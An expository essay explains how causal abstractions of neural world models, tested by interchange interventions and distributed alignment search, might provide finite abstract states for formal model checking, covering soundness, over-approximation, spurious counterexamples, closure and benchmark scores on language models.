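# Can causal abstractions of neural world models supply states for formal verification?

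## What does it take to check a neural world model through a smaller model?

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment changes, given its present state and an action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to predict the results of actions before taking them, and engineers use them to test controllers when tests on real hardware would be slow or dangerous. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible behavior of a system. Applied to a world model, it could prove that the model never predicts, say, a collision under a given controller. But the most automatic verification tools work on systems with finitely many states, and a world model stores its state as hundreds or thousands of real numbers.

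Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, build causal abstractions, which are small causal models whose variables they match to parts of a network. They test these models by intervening on the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). The variables might also serve as the states of a small model that a verification tool could check in place of the network. Whether they can depends on what a proof requires of its states.

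### World models and rollouts

Many recent world models use an encoder to turn an observation into a latent state, rather than predicting the next camera image directly from the last one. The latent state is the vector of activations that represents the situation at one time step. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a summary of the information necessary for predicting the future. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) write the prediction as a function that takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Feeding each output back in as the next input, with a new action each time, produces a sequence of latent states called a rollout. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence of transitions in the real environment. A rollout and a trajectory can start from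 the same situation and diverge after a few steps.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, studied a small neural world model of two round objects that move and collide in a flat arena. Eight numbers, the coordinates of the objects' positions and velocities, fully describe the physical state. The network's latent state has 192 numbers, none of which is reserved by design for a position or a velocity. In the main experiments, the network runs for 12 steps without new observations.

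### Transition systems and model checking

Verification starts from a transition system, which Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) define in *Model Checking and Abstraction* as a set of states, a subset of those states in which the system may start, and a relation that lists which state may follow which. Model checking is an automatic procedure that decides whether a finite transition system satisfies a precisely stated property. A safety property, for example, requires that some bad state never occurs. To check it, the procedure starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow one already collected, until it finds no new ones. This must end because there are finitely many states. If the collection includes the bad state, the tool prints a path that leads to it, called a counterexample. Otherwise the property holds for every run, of any length.

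In *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, Katoen (2007) describes three processes that share a variable x. One adds 1 while x is below 200, another subtracts 1 while x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 when it equals 200. The model checker found a run in which x falls below 0, although these conditions seem to keep it between 0 and 200. With x at 200, the subtracting process checks that x is above 0. Before it subtracts, the resetting process sets x to 0, and the subtraction then makes x −1. A tester could run the program for a long time without hitting that order of events, and Katoen notes that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence.

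### A cart and its six-state model

A world model as it stands is no use to such a tool, because its latent states form a continuum. Consider a network that predicts the motion of a cart rolling towards a wall. The cart is invented, but its latent state has 192 numbers, like that of Liu and Chen's network. The concrete system has four parts:

- the latent states z, which are vectors of 192 real numbers;
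- two actions, brake and coast;
- the update function f, which gives the next latent state f(z, a) for latent state z and action a;
- the initial set Z₀ of latent states in which a rollout may begin, here all with the cart still far from the wall.

A simple controller lets the cart coast while it is far from the wall and brakes from then on. Without a controller, the cart could coast into the wall at full speed, so there would be no safety property to prove.

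The abstract model replaces the 192 numbers with two variables, distance (far, near or contact) and speed (slow or fast), which give six abstract states. The variables are coarse because each of their few values stands for many latent states. The abstraction map α assigns every latent state z a value for both variables, such as α(z) = (near, fast). The property to prove is "never in contact while fast", which means that no rollout from Z₀ reaches a latent state z with α(z) = (contact, fast).

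The six states still need transitions. The abstract model must have a transition from s to s′ under action a whenever some latent state z, reachable by a rollout from Z₀, satisfies α(z) = s and α(f(z, a)) = s′. One such latent state is enough, however rare or odd. The model must also include α(z) as an initial state for every z in Z₀. A model that meets these conditions is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly more. Clarke, Grumberg and Long count all concrete states, reachable or not, and call the model with only the required transitions the "minimal abstraction". Their definition of an abstraction also permits any additional transitions.

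The abstract model usually has several possible next states even where the network has exactly one. From (near, fast), braking may leave the cart near and fast, or near and slow, because some latent states behind that label have the cart just entering the zone at top speed and others have it almost slowed down. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, found the same effect when they compressed the states of simulated systems. If the compressed space has fewer dimensions than the dynamics need, a point in it has several possible successors. The effect does not occur if the coarse variables have closure, meaning that their present values and the action determine their next values, whatever the rest of the latent state holds. The rule can be met without closure, as long as the abstract model includes every successor.

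Randomness makes this harder. Oh notes that many world models draw the next latent state at random from a predicted distribution, and the rule has to count every latent state the draw could produce. If the distribution is Gaussian, a draw can in principle land anywhere, so every abstract state becomes a possible successor of every other. The cart is an easier case because its update function is deterministic.

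### Why the proof carries over, and how it fails

For any rollout z₀, z₁, z₂, …, the sequence α(z₀), α(z₁), α(z₂), … is a path in the abstract model. The first latent state lies in Z₀, so α(z₀) is an initial abstract state. Each step starts from a reachable latent state, so the rule has placed a transition from α(zₜ) to α(zₜ₊₁). If the model checker establishes that no path in the abstract model visits (contact, fast), then no rollout reaches a latent state that α maps to (contact, fast). This guarantee, that a property proved of the abstract model also holds of the concrete system, is called soundness. The argument uses no averages or probabilities, and it covers rollouts of every length.

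The same reasoning works for relations looser than a function such as α. *Simulation Preorder* (Katoen, 2007) gives the general form, a simulation relation between concrete and abstract states that meets three conditions. Every concrete initial state has a related abstract initial state. Related states carry the same labels (here, whether the state counts as contact at speed). Whenever a concrete state can make a step, each abstract state related to it can make a step to a state related to the outcome. In the cart example, the relation pairs each z with α(z). The condition on labels needs care when the unsafe region has an awkward shape in latent space. Reed and colleagues cautiously treat every abstract region that overlaps their enlarged estimate of where the unsafe states land as unsafe.

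Now suppose that the builder of the abstract model cannot examine all reachable latent states, and instead runs 100,000 rollouts and adds a transition to the model for every step that occurs in them. Suppose also that in one rollout per million the network passes through a small region of latent states from which a braking cart goes straight from (near, fast) to (contact, fast). The chance that none of the 100,000 rollouts reaches this region is about 90%. In that case the model lacks the transition, and the model checker searches all six states and reports that the property holds, even though the network violates it. Six states and two actions allow 72 possible transitions, and the checker can still miss the crash when the model has 71 of them right, if the missing one leads to the crash. A missing transition elsewhere can have the same effect if it makes the states that lead to the crash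 unreachable in the model.

Extra transitions don't cause this problem, because they can only add paths. If the enlarged model never reaches (contact, fast), the network doesn't either. Their drawback is false alarms, which are counterexamples in the abstract model that no rollout follows.

The cart example shows how false alarms arise. Suppose braking from top speed takes three steps and the near zone is five steps deep. Every rollout starts far away and the controller brakes as soon as the cart enters the zone, so the cart is always slow before it touches the wall. Some latent states still place a fast cart one step from the wall. The map labels them (near, fast), and braking from them leads to (contact, fast). No rollout under this controller reaches these states, so the rule does not require the transition. But nobody has an exact description of the reachable set of a 192-dimensional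 network. Anyone who did could search it directly for a crash and would not need an abstract model. A careful builder therefore uses a larger set that certainly contains the reachable one, and if that set includes these states, the transition goes into the model. The model checker then reports a path from (far, fast) through (near, fast) to (contact, fast), which is a false alarm.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call such counterexamples "spurious" in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* and illustrate them with a traffic light. If green and yellow are merged into a single state, "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red. They test each counterexample against the concrete system and, if the system cannot reproduce it, split the abstract state that caused it. For the cart, that would mean dividing "near" into two zones.

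A failed check on the abstract model therefore does not by itself show that the original system fails. Only positive results carry over, which Katoen calls weak preservation. Reed and colleagues sort abstract states into three groups: those from which the system certainly meets its specification, those from which it certainly does not, and those for which neither is established. Their largest case was a simulated robot with a neural controller and 26 state variables, mostly distance readings. They compressed these variables to two dimensions and proved the specification for about 48% of the compressed space. In a smaller case with an obstacle, they found the same kind of false alarm in a working system as in the cart example, because some paths crossed the obstacle's region in the compressed space while the system itself stayed clear of it.

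Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A six-state model with all 72 transitions is a sound abstraction of any network, but it can't be used to prove anything about the cart. Proving something requires leaving transitions out and justifying each omission.

### From the network to the world

So far, the question has been whether the six-state model contains every rollout of the network. The network can also differ from the real cart, and even a perfect abstraction does not reduce that difference. To eliminate it, according to Sommer and Schilling, the latent world model must be exact. This means that, for every situation and every action, encoding the situation and then applying the network's update gives the same latent state as letting the real environment take its step and encoding the result. Checking this requires knowledge of the environment's own dynamics, which analysis of the network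 cannot provide. If the training data came only from dry floors, the network may predict that the cart stops in time on a wet floor where the real cart slides. A sound abstract model would reproduce this mistaken prediction, and the model checker would certify it.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the camera of a braking vehicle with a small world model that generates the images the controller acts on. On the colour-image version of the benchmark, they classified over 80% of the state space as safe or unsafe. They write that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model is faithful, which experiments in the environment can test. By contrast, a proof that the abstract model is faithful to the network is at least conceivable, because both are mathematical objects that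 a researcher can inspect in full.

### Where the coarse variables come from

Distance and speed are the obvious coarse variables for a cart, and the example assumed a map α that computes them from the latent state. For a real network, the choice of coarse variables determines whether the check is feasible and whether its result is useful.

The mechanical alternative is to divide the latent space into a grid. Even a very crude grid, which only halves the range of each coordinate, has 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, abstract states for a 192-dimensional network. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) point out in *Neural Abstractions* that grids grow exponentially as they get finer, and that the largest model in the annual competition for verifying nonlinear systems had 7 variables. A large number of states doesn't by itself rule out verification. Clarke, Grumberg and Long verified a processor circuit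 with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. But that circuit had 64 registers of 64 bits each, all with known roles, and the researchers could derive abstractions directly from the program text that described it, for instance by keeping a single bit of a number or its remainder after division. The latent coordinates of a world model have no such description, and Akinwande and colleagues observe that they typically have no physical meaning.

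A small set of variables can also be useless. A model using only the cart's speed and colour would be tiny but could not express the property. A model using distance and speed could express it, but would raise many false alarms if the boundary between far and near were badly placed. Reed and colleagues compared two abstractions of a system with six state variables and no obstacle. A grid over the original variables ran for more than 3,000 seconds, longer than their whole method took, and the only states it proved would reach the goal were those already in it. An abstraction over two learned variables, with fewer abstract states, proved that the system reaches its goal from the entire compressed space.

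Good variables have mostly come from people. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues described abstraction as typically a manual process that takes considerable creativity, and automated it in hardware design for that reason. For neural controllers, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) says that a significant drawback of one abstraction method is that users have to supply the predicates, the yes-or-no conditions that define the abstract states. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) adds that algorithms that find small abstractions tend to be slow, while faster ones tend to produce unwieldy abstractions. Abate's programme largely avoids finite models and searches for certificates, functions of the concrete state whose properties prove the claim directly.

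Interpretability could help here, because a network that predicts carts well may have learned to compute with something like distance and speed. If researchers can locate those quantities in the latent state, they have candidate coarse variables that are few in number and meaningful to the person who writes the specification. But Liu and Chen stress that a physical quantity can be decodable from a latent state without playing any part in how the network computes the next one. An abstraction map built on such a quantity is still legitimate, but the next value of the coarse variable then depends on other parts of the latent state, and the rule for adding transitions may add so many that nothing can be proved from the abstract model. Causal abstraction looks more promising than decoding alone because its standard test, the interchange intervention, examines what the network does with a variable.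 The test replaces part of the network's activations on one input with the values they take on another.

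## What is a causal abstraction of a network, and how is one tested?

An interchange intervention tests the claim that particular activations in a network play the role of a variable in a small model. Researchers state this claim exactly by describing both the network and the small model as causal models and defining when the small model is an abstraction of the network.

### Causal models and interventions

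*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Its main example is a causal model that solves the hierarchical equality task. The input is four shapes x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), meaning that both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise.

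An obvious solution to the task gives a causal model with seven variables. Four hold the shapes, Y₁ records whether the first pair matches, Y₂ records whether the second does, and the output Z is True when Y₁ and Y₂ have the same value.

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the activations of its units, and each unit's mechanism is the calculation defined by its weights and activation function. Geiger and colleagues point out that a researcher can read and set every variable in a network exactly, which isn't possible in other complicated systems such as the weather or an economy.

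An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the others unchanged. Given four pentagons, the seven-variable model computes Y₁ = True, Y₂ = True and Z = True. If an intervention sets Y₁ to False, Z becomes False even though the shapes are the same. The intervention separates the effect of Y₁ on the output from the effect of the shapes that normally determine Y₁.

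### The commuting condition

Two maps connect the network to the high-level model. The state map τ takes a complete set of values for the network's variables and returns values for the high-level variables. (The abstraction map α of the cart example is the part of τ that applies to the latent state.) The intervention map ω takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the high-level model. If L is the network and H the high-level model, the high-level model is an exact description of the network when

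τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers.

Here Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, and Solve gives the values of all variables after the mechanisms have run. The equation holds if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The second is to translate the intervention and then run the high-level model under it. When the results always match, mathematicians say that the diagram of these steps commutes.

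For the cart, a researcher could change the activations so that α labels the latent state (near, slow), let the network predict one step of braking, and label the outcome with α. The researcher would then set the small model to (near, slow) and compare its next state under braking with that label. The condition fails if the two differ for any intervention that ω covers. How much the condition establishes therefore depends on which interventions ω covers, and most work on the definition has addressed that question.

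### From exact transformations to distributed abstractions

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". They used probabilistic models, in which background conditions vary at random, and required the two routes to give the same distribution over high-level outcomes. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that this condition is far too weak, because even unrelated models can satisfy it. If two models have fixed background conditions and allow no interventions, each can produce only one outcome. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, using a τ that sends every state of one to the only outcome of the other.

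Requiring the condition to hold for every probability distribution removes that example, but a free choice of ω can still let two different models each pass as a description of the other. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which X₂ copies X₁ with one in which the two are independent. Both pass if ω may translate "set X₁ to 0" in one model as "set both to 0" in the other. Their definition therefore has τ determine ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states compatible with the low-level intervention to exactly the states compatible with the high-level one. They also require τ to reach every high-level state.

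The types of abstraction in current use build on this definition:

- **Strong abstraction** requires every possible intervention on the high-level variables to have a counterpart in the network.
- **Constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them.
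- **Distributed abstraction** allows an invertible alignment map to transform each layer's activations first, and then looks for the groups among the transformed coordinates.
- **Input-restricted abstraction** counts only interventions that set variables to values which some input, possibly combined with other such interventions, really produces.

Strong abstraction is hard to satisfy even for simple summaries. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500, and no change to the pixels can fix one count and leave the other free to take any value. Similarly, if the cart is safe, no reachable latent state has the label (contact, fast), so an intervention that makes a touching cart fast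 must produce an unreachable latent state.

Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to neural networks in papers from 2020 and 2021. The early methods matched each high-level variable with a group of neurons, but one neuron often contributes to several quantities. *Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, therefore extends the theory to distributed abstraction, which allows interventions on quantities spread over overlapping sets of neurons. It also notes that abstract interpretation, a long-established framework for analysing programs, can be understood as a special case of constructive abstraction.

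The names "distributed" and "input-restricted" in the list follow *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which observes that practitioners typically test abstractions that are both. The input restriction makes testing practical, because nobody can try every vector of real numbers. But a successful test therefore does not show how the network treats activations that no input produces.

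### One interchange intervention by hand

In an interchange intervention, the network runs on a base input, but some of its activations are replaced with those it produces on a source input. The high-level model also runs on the base input, with the matching variable set to its value on the source input. The test passes if the two outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that solves the equality task. A simplified version is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let a triangle be the number 1, a square 3 and a pentagon 6. Two units compare the first pair, with activations max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and two more units do the same for x₃ and x₄. Let p be the sum of the first two activations and q the sum of the other two, so that p is 0 exactly when the first pair matches. The rest of the network computes

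s = |p − q| − 0.9 (p + q)

and answers False if s is positive and True otherwise.

The base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The hypothesis is that the two units for the first pair correspond to Y₁. The high-level model has Y₁ = True and Y₂ = False on the base input, and Y₁ = False on the source input. Putting the source value of Y₁ into the base run makes both variables False, so the expected output is True.

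| Run | First-pair units | Second-pair units | s | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.2 | False |
| Source input | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2 | False |
| Base input, first-pair units from source | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | −3.6 | True |

The network gives the expected answer, so it passes the test. This pair of inputs is informative because both ordinary runs end in False, so a network that ignored the swap or repeated its answer to the source input would have failed.

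With three shapes in four places, there are only 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. Geiger and colleagues supply a program that confirms the commuting condition for their handmade network on all of these combinations, so the abstraction does not have to be estimated for this network and these inputs.

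### Interchange intervention accuracy

Larger networks have too many inputs for a complete check, and few pass every test anyway. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tests passed. For N pairs of base input bⱼ and source input sⱼ,

IIA = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[ L(bⱼ, A ← A(sⱼ)) = H(bⱼ, Y ← Y(sⱼ)) ].

Here A stands for the chosen activations, Y for the matching high-level variable, and the arrow for replacing a value with the one from the source run. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If every base input is its own source, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

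A wrong hypothesis can still pass many tests. Suppose a researcher matches Y₁ with only one of the two first-pair units, the one that is active when x₂ is larger than x₁. In the example above, that unit is 0 on both inputs, so the swap has no effect, the network answers False and the test fails. Yet this mistaken match scores 67% over all 6,561 pairs. Swapping no activations scores 56%, because base and source often agree on whether x₁ equals x₂. An IIA in the sixties is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline from the same pairs.

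The average also depends on how the researcher draws the pairs, and an estimate from a finite sample needs a confidence interval. Under Geiger and colleagues' general definition, IIA is one of many ways to grade an approximate abstraction. Others can compare all the high-level variables instead of only the output, or replace the average with another statistic. In 2019, Beckers and two colleagues proposed using the largest disagreement over all interventions. This worst-case measure is closer to the aim of verification, but testing a sample of interventions cannot establish its value.

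### Distributed alignment search

Unlike in the handmade network, nobody knows which units of a trained network carry Y₁, and the variable may not sit in separate units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose two hidden units store two bits, rotated by 20 degrees. Each unit holds a mixture of both bits, so swapping either unit's value disturbs both. Rotating the activations back gives each bit its own coordinate, which a researcher can then swap.

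Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to replace brute-force search over groups of neurons.

1. The researcher picks a layer with d units, a high-level variable such as Y₁, and a number k of directions to search for. The alignment map is an orthogonal d × d matrix W, which starts out random. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and the inverse of W is simply its transpose Wᵀ.
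2. The network runs on a base input and a source input, which gives the activation vectors h_b and h_s. Multiplying by W expresses both in the new coordinates.
3. The first k coordinates of W h_b take the values of the first k coordinates of W h_s. These k coordinates span the subspace that the hypothesis assigns to Y₁.
4. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network finishes its computation from there.
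5. The high-level model makes the same swap and supplies the correct answer y. The cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to y after the swap. Gradient descent changes W to reduce this loss over many pairs, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In one formula, steps 2 to 4 replace h_b with

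h′ = Wᵀ (M W h_s + (I − M) W h_b),

where I is the identity matrix and M is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros.

The held-out pairs matter because training selects W for high agreement. Sutter and colleagues also note that DAS mostly ignores how the state map is constructed, apart from its value at the output. DAS finds k directions but gives no rule for assigning True or False to a point in the subspace. Geiger and colleagues define this rule through the inputs. Activations that occur on some input get the value that the high-level variable has on that input, and activations that no input produces get no value. If two inputs produce the same activations but different high-level values, the abstraction fails. For the cart, DAS could find a direction that encodes distance, but to obtain α, someone would still have to specify where along that direction "near" begins and label every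 latent state that a rollout can reach.

In its first two experiments, DAS found perfect matches, one for equality relations and one for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). However, the entailment subspace split further into parts that stood for the identities of individual words, which did not happen with the equality subspaces. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment on a three-layer network with 16 units per layer, scores with an orthogonal matrix dropped substantially in the third layer. They also tried non-linear alignment maps, which raise scores even where the network does not use the proposed variables.

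Choosing k was an early obstacle to studying larger models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed it in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the instruction-following language model Alpaca. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns where each variable's subspace ends. A mask with values between 0 and 1 lets gradient descent adjust this boundary along with the rotation. The computation needed for the search grows only with the number of high-level variables, instead of with that number times the number of dimensions.

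### Scores on language models

Individual studies used their own tasks, which made their scores hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with fixed pairs of inputs. Its section on causal variables scores four tasks by IIA:

- simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the position of the right answer and its letter as the variables;
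- ARC (Easy), a set of grade-school science questions in the same format and with the same variables;
- questions about a city, with its continent, country and language as the variables;
- two-digit addition, with the carried one as the variable.

The pairs are meant to separate variables that usually go together. In a multiple-choice pair, the right answer can differ in both position and letter between the base and source questions. If the swapped activations encode the position, the network should answer with the letter at that position in the base question. If they encode the letter, it should answer with the source's letter, wherever that letter appears in the base question. For addition, a pair might combine the base 17 + 25 with the source 30 + 47. The source sum involves no carry, so successfully swapping the carry variable changes the answer from 42 to 32.

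Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap. One swaps the full activation vector. The others learn a mask that selects single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Later in 2025, one team submitted two extensions of DAS to a competition on the same benchmark, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) evaluated them in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Both extensions pass the features through a non-linear function, and one adds a small neural network during training. The table gives the IIA in per cent at the best layer of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. For the extensions, it shows the better of the two results, or a dash where the team submitted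 nothing.

| Variable | Full vector | Autoencoder features | Principal components | Neurons | DAS | Extended DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice: position | 68 | 65 | 74 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| ARC (Easy): letter | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 99 | – |
| ARC (Easy): position | 72 | 67 | 83 | 82 | 84 | – |
| City: continent | 62 | 72 | 74 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
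| City: country | 53 | 57 | 54 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| City: language | 57 | 57 | 57 | 64 | 70 | 79 |
| Addition: carried one | 45 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 65 | 65 |

The perfect scores for the answer letter are not very impressive, because swapping the whole vector also achieves them. Late enough in the computation, the activations contain little besides the answer letter that affects the answer. Position is a better test, and DAS clearly leads on it for the colour questions. DAS's scores also depend heavily on the layer. Averaging over all layers lowers them from 91 to 77 for position and from 64 to 58 for country.

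Every method did poorly on addition. On Gemma 2, a smaller model, DAS reached only 35, and Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results as no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried one, or may store it in a form that rotations cannot isolate. The schoolbook algorithm adds correctly, but the network may not add that way. Similarly, an engineer could choose coarse variables that describe the world well but that the world model does not use.

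All these figures leave out the network's mistakes, because Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the model answers the base or the source question wrongly. That is reasonable for locating a mechanism, but verification is meant to find unexpected predictions. The colour results also rest on little data, with 50 questions in the private test set.

The extended versions of DAS raised the score for country by 15 points. Arad and colleagues call for further checks before attributing the gain to the network, because a flexible enough map can find features that the network does not have.

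*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces directions that apply everywhere in activation space with local ones. The method divides the space into thousands of overlapping regions and describes each activation by its region and its position there. It learns the regions without a high-level model, then uses a mask to select the relevant ones. On the benchmark's validation data, it scored slightly higher than DAS for the continent of a city, with 85.7 against 84.2 on Gemma 2 and 81.6 against 81.1 on Llama 3.1. It scored lower than DAS on the other variables, by more than 20 points for Llama 3.1 on the colour questions.

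In a further experiment on Gemma 2, Shafran and colleagues allowed the mask to use only the centres of the regions, not the positions within them. Scores for the city variables hardly changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. Since there are finitely many regions, the region an activation belongs to could come close to serving as a coarse variable in such cases, without further processing. On the colour questions, the same restriction cut the score from 80 to 39, which suggests that the model encodes the position of the right answer in finer differences within a region.

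## When does a causal abstraction give states that a model checker can use?

A model checker needs a transition system, so a finite set of labels for activations must come with a specification of which label can follow which. The experiments on language models examined a single answer to a single question. A world model applies the same update function repeatedly, so a causal abstraction of it has to describe how the coarse variables change from step to step.

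### The unrolled network

Researchers usually define causal abstraction for models without loops. Unrolling removes a world model's loop by giving each time step its own copy of every variable. The unrolled network has latent states z₀, z₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, and the same update function f computes each zₜ₊₁ from zₜ and aₜ. The high-level model has the same shape, with a coarse state sₜ in place of zₜ and a function g that computes sₜ₊₁ from sₜ and aₜ. The abstraction map α links zₜ to sₜ at every step. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, draw environments the same way, assuming that the state at one time step can affect only the current reward and the next state.

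Causal models can be combined with transition systems. *Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) adds interventions to transition systems. These interventions replace the rule by which a component changes, instead of only fixing a value, and the system then continues under the new rule. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) defines over-approximations of "causal transition systems" and refines them with counterexamples, much as Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues did for hardware. The formalism therefore allows a causal abstraction to serve as the model that gets checked, but the difficulty is how closely the abstraction has to match the network.

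### From the commuting condition to soundness

Let R be the set of latent states that rollouts from Z₀ can reach under the permitted actions. Two conditions are enough for a sound abstract model:

- For every z in R and every action a permitted there, α(f(z, a)) = g(α(z), a).
- The coarse variables fix the safety label, so R never contains a safe and an unsafe latent state with the same coarse values.

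The abstract model starts in the states α(z₀), for all z₀ in Z₀, and moves from s to g(s, a) under action a. Take any rollout, and let the abstract model start from s₀ = α(z₀) and follow the same actions. If the two agree at step t, so that α(zₜ) = sₜ, then

α(zₜ₊₁) = α(f(zₜ, aₜ)) = g(α(zₜ), aₜ) = g(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁.

They agree at the start, so they agree at every later step. Every rollout therefore has a matching path in the abstract model, and soundness follows as it did for over-approximations.

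An exact match also ensures that every path of the abstract model corresponds to a real rollout, which an over-approximation does not guarantee. Each path starts from α(z₀) for some z₀ in Z₀, and the rollout from that z₀ under the same actions has the same labels at every step. Counterexamples are therefore always real if the controller chooses its actions from the coarse variables alone. The cart's controller does, since its action depends only on whether the cart is far from the wall. If a controller uses finer information, the abstract model must allow every action that the controller might take in a given coarse state, and false alarms become possible again.

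An exact causal abstraction satisfies the first condition if it covers enough interventions. Suppose we set zₜ to a reachable latent state z and aₜ to an action a. The next label is then α(f(z, a)) in the network and g(α(z), a) in the high-level model, and the commuting condition requires the two to be equal. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Erik and co-authors call an explanation that passes such step-by-step comparisons a "locally consistent abstraction". They note that the commuting condition holds for the whole graph if the steps match exactly on all possible inputs.

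### Closure

The first condition implies closure. If two reachable latent states have the same coarse values, g assigns both the same next coarse values under any given action, so the network must too. Conversely, if the coarse variables have closure, one can define g by recording the next coarse values for each coarse state and action.

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has a closely related concept called bisimulation. Zhang and colleagues call two states bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and, under every action, the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. A dishwashing robot can treat two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper as one state, because the wallpaper never affects what happens to the dishes. For verification, the safety label replaces the reward.

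Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, keeping the variables that directly determine the reward, together with all their ancestors in the causal graph, gives a valid abstraction. The direct causes alone may not be enough. In CartPole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the present reward, but predicting later rewards also requires both velocities. The same applies to safety labels. If the brakes of the cart in the running example weaken when they are hot, brake temperature should be one of the variables, even though it doesn't appear in the property "never in contact while fast".

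A state that is closed when its quantities are exact numbers can lose closure when a quantity is divided into a few values. This happened with the label (near, fast), because some braking carts with that label stay fast and others become slow. Beckers and Halpern give a similar warning about merging variables: replacing X, Y and Z with their sum is a mistake if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. *Compact but Moving* (2026) notes that a low-dimensional latent state need not be closed either. For example, Liu and Chen steered their world model's rollouts through four directions that do not form a closed state.

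Without closure, g has to return a set of possible next states, and soundness requires that set to contain α(f(z, a)) for every reachable z. If g always returns every abstract state, the model has all 72 transitions and is sound but useless. A deterministic model of the cart has only 12 transitions, one for each combination of six states and two actions. If it gives the right next state in 99.9% of steps, it is still unsound, because one step in a thousand leads to a state that the model excludes. Adding the missing transitions restores soundness, but the property may no longer hold.

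### What interchange tests leave unchecked

An ordinary interchange test compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition for a world model also covers the next coarse state. Erik and co-authors illustrate the difference with an extreme case in which both outputs are constant, so any account of what happens inside the network scores 100%. They mention one exception, from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues: a perfect score does imply a valid abstraction if the high-level model has only one variable between its inputs and its output.

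*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice. They assembled ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population and a processor chip, each with a known correct high-level description and deliberately broken alternatives. They also designed six experiments in which the broken description is hard to tell from the correct one. IIA detected two of the six failures. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It can score any of the high-level variables, and it perturbs the low-level variables that the description leaves out. In two of the experiments, one with a hidden common cause and one with a leak from an omitted variable, only the versions of the measure that perturbed the omitted variables detected the fault. In a world model, the omitted variables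 are the parts of the latent state that α ignores, so these faults are failures of closure or closely related to them.

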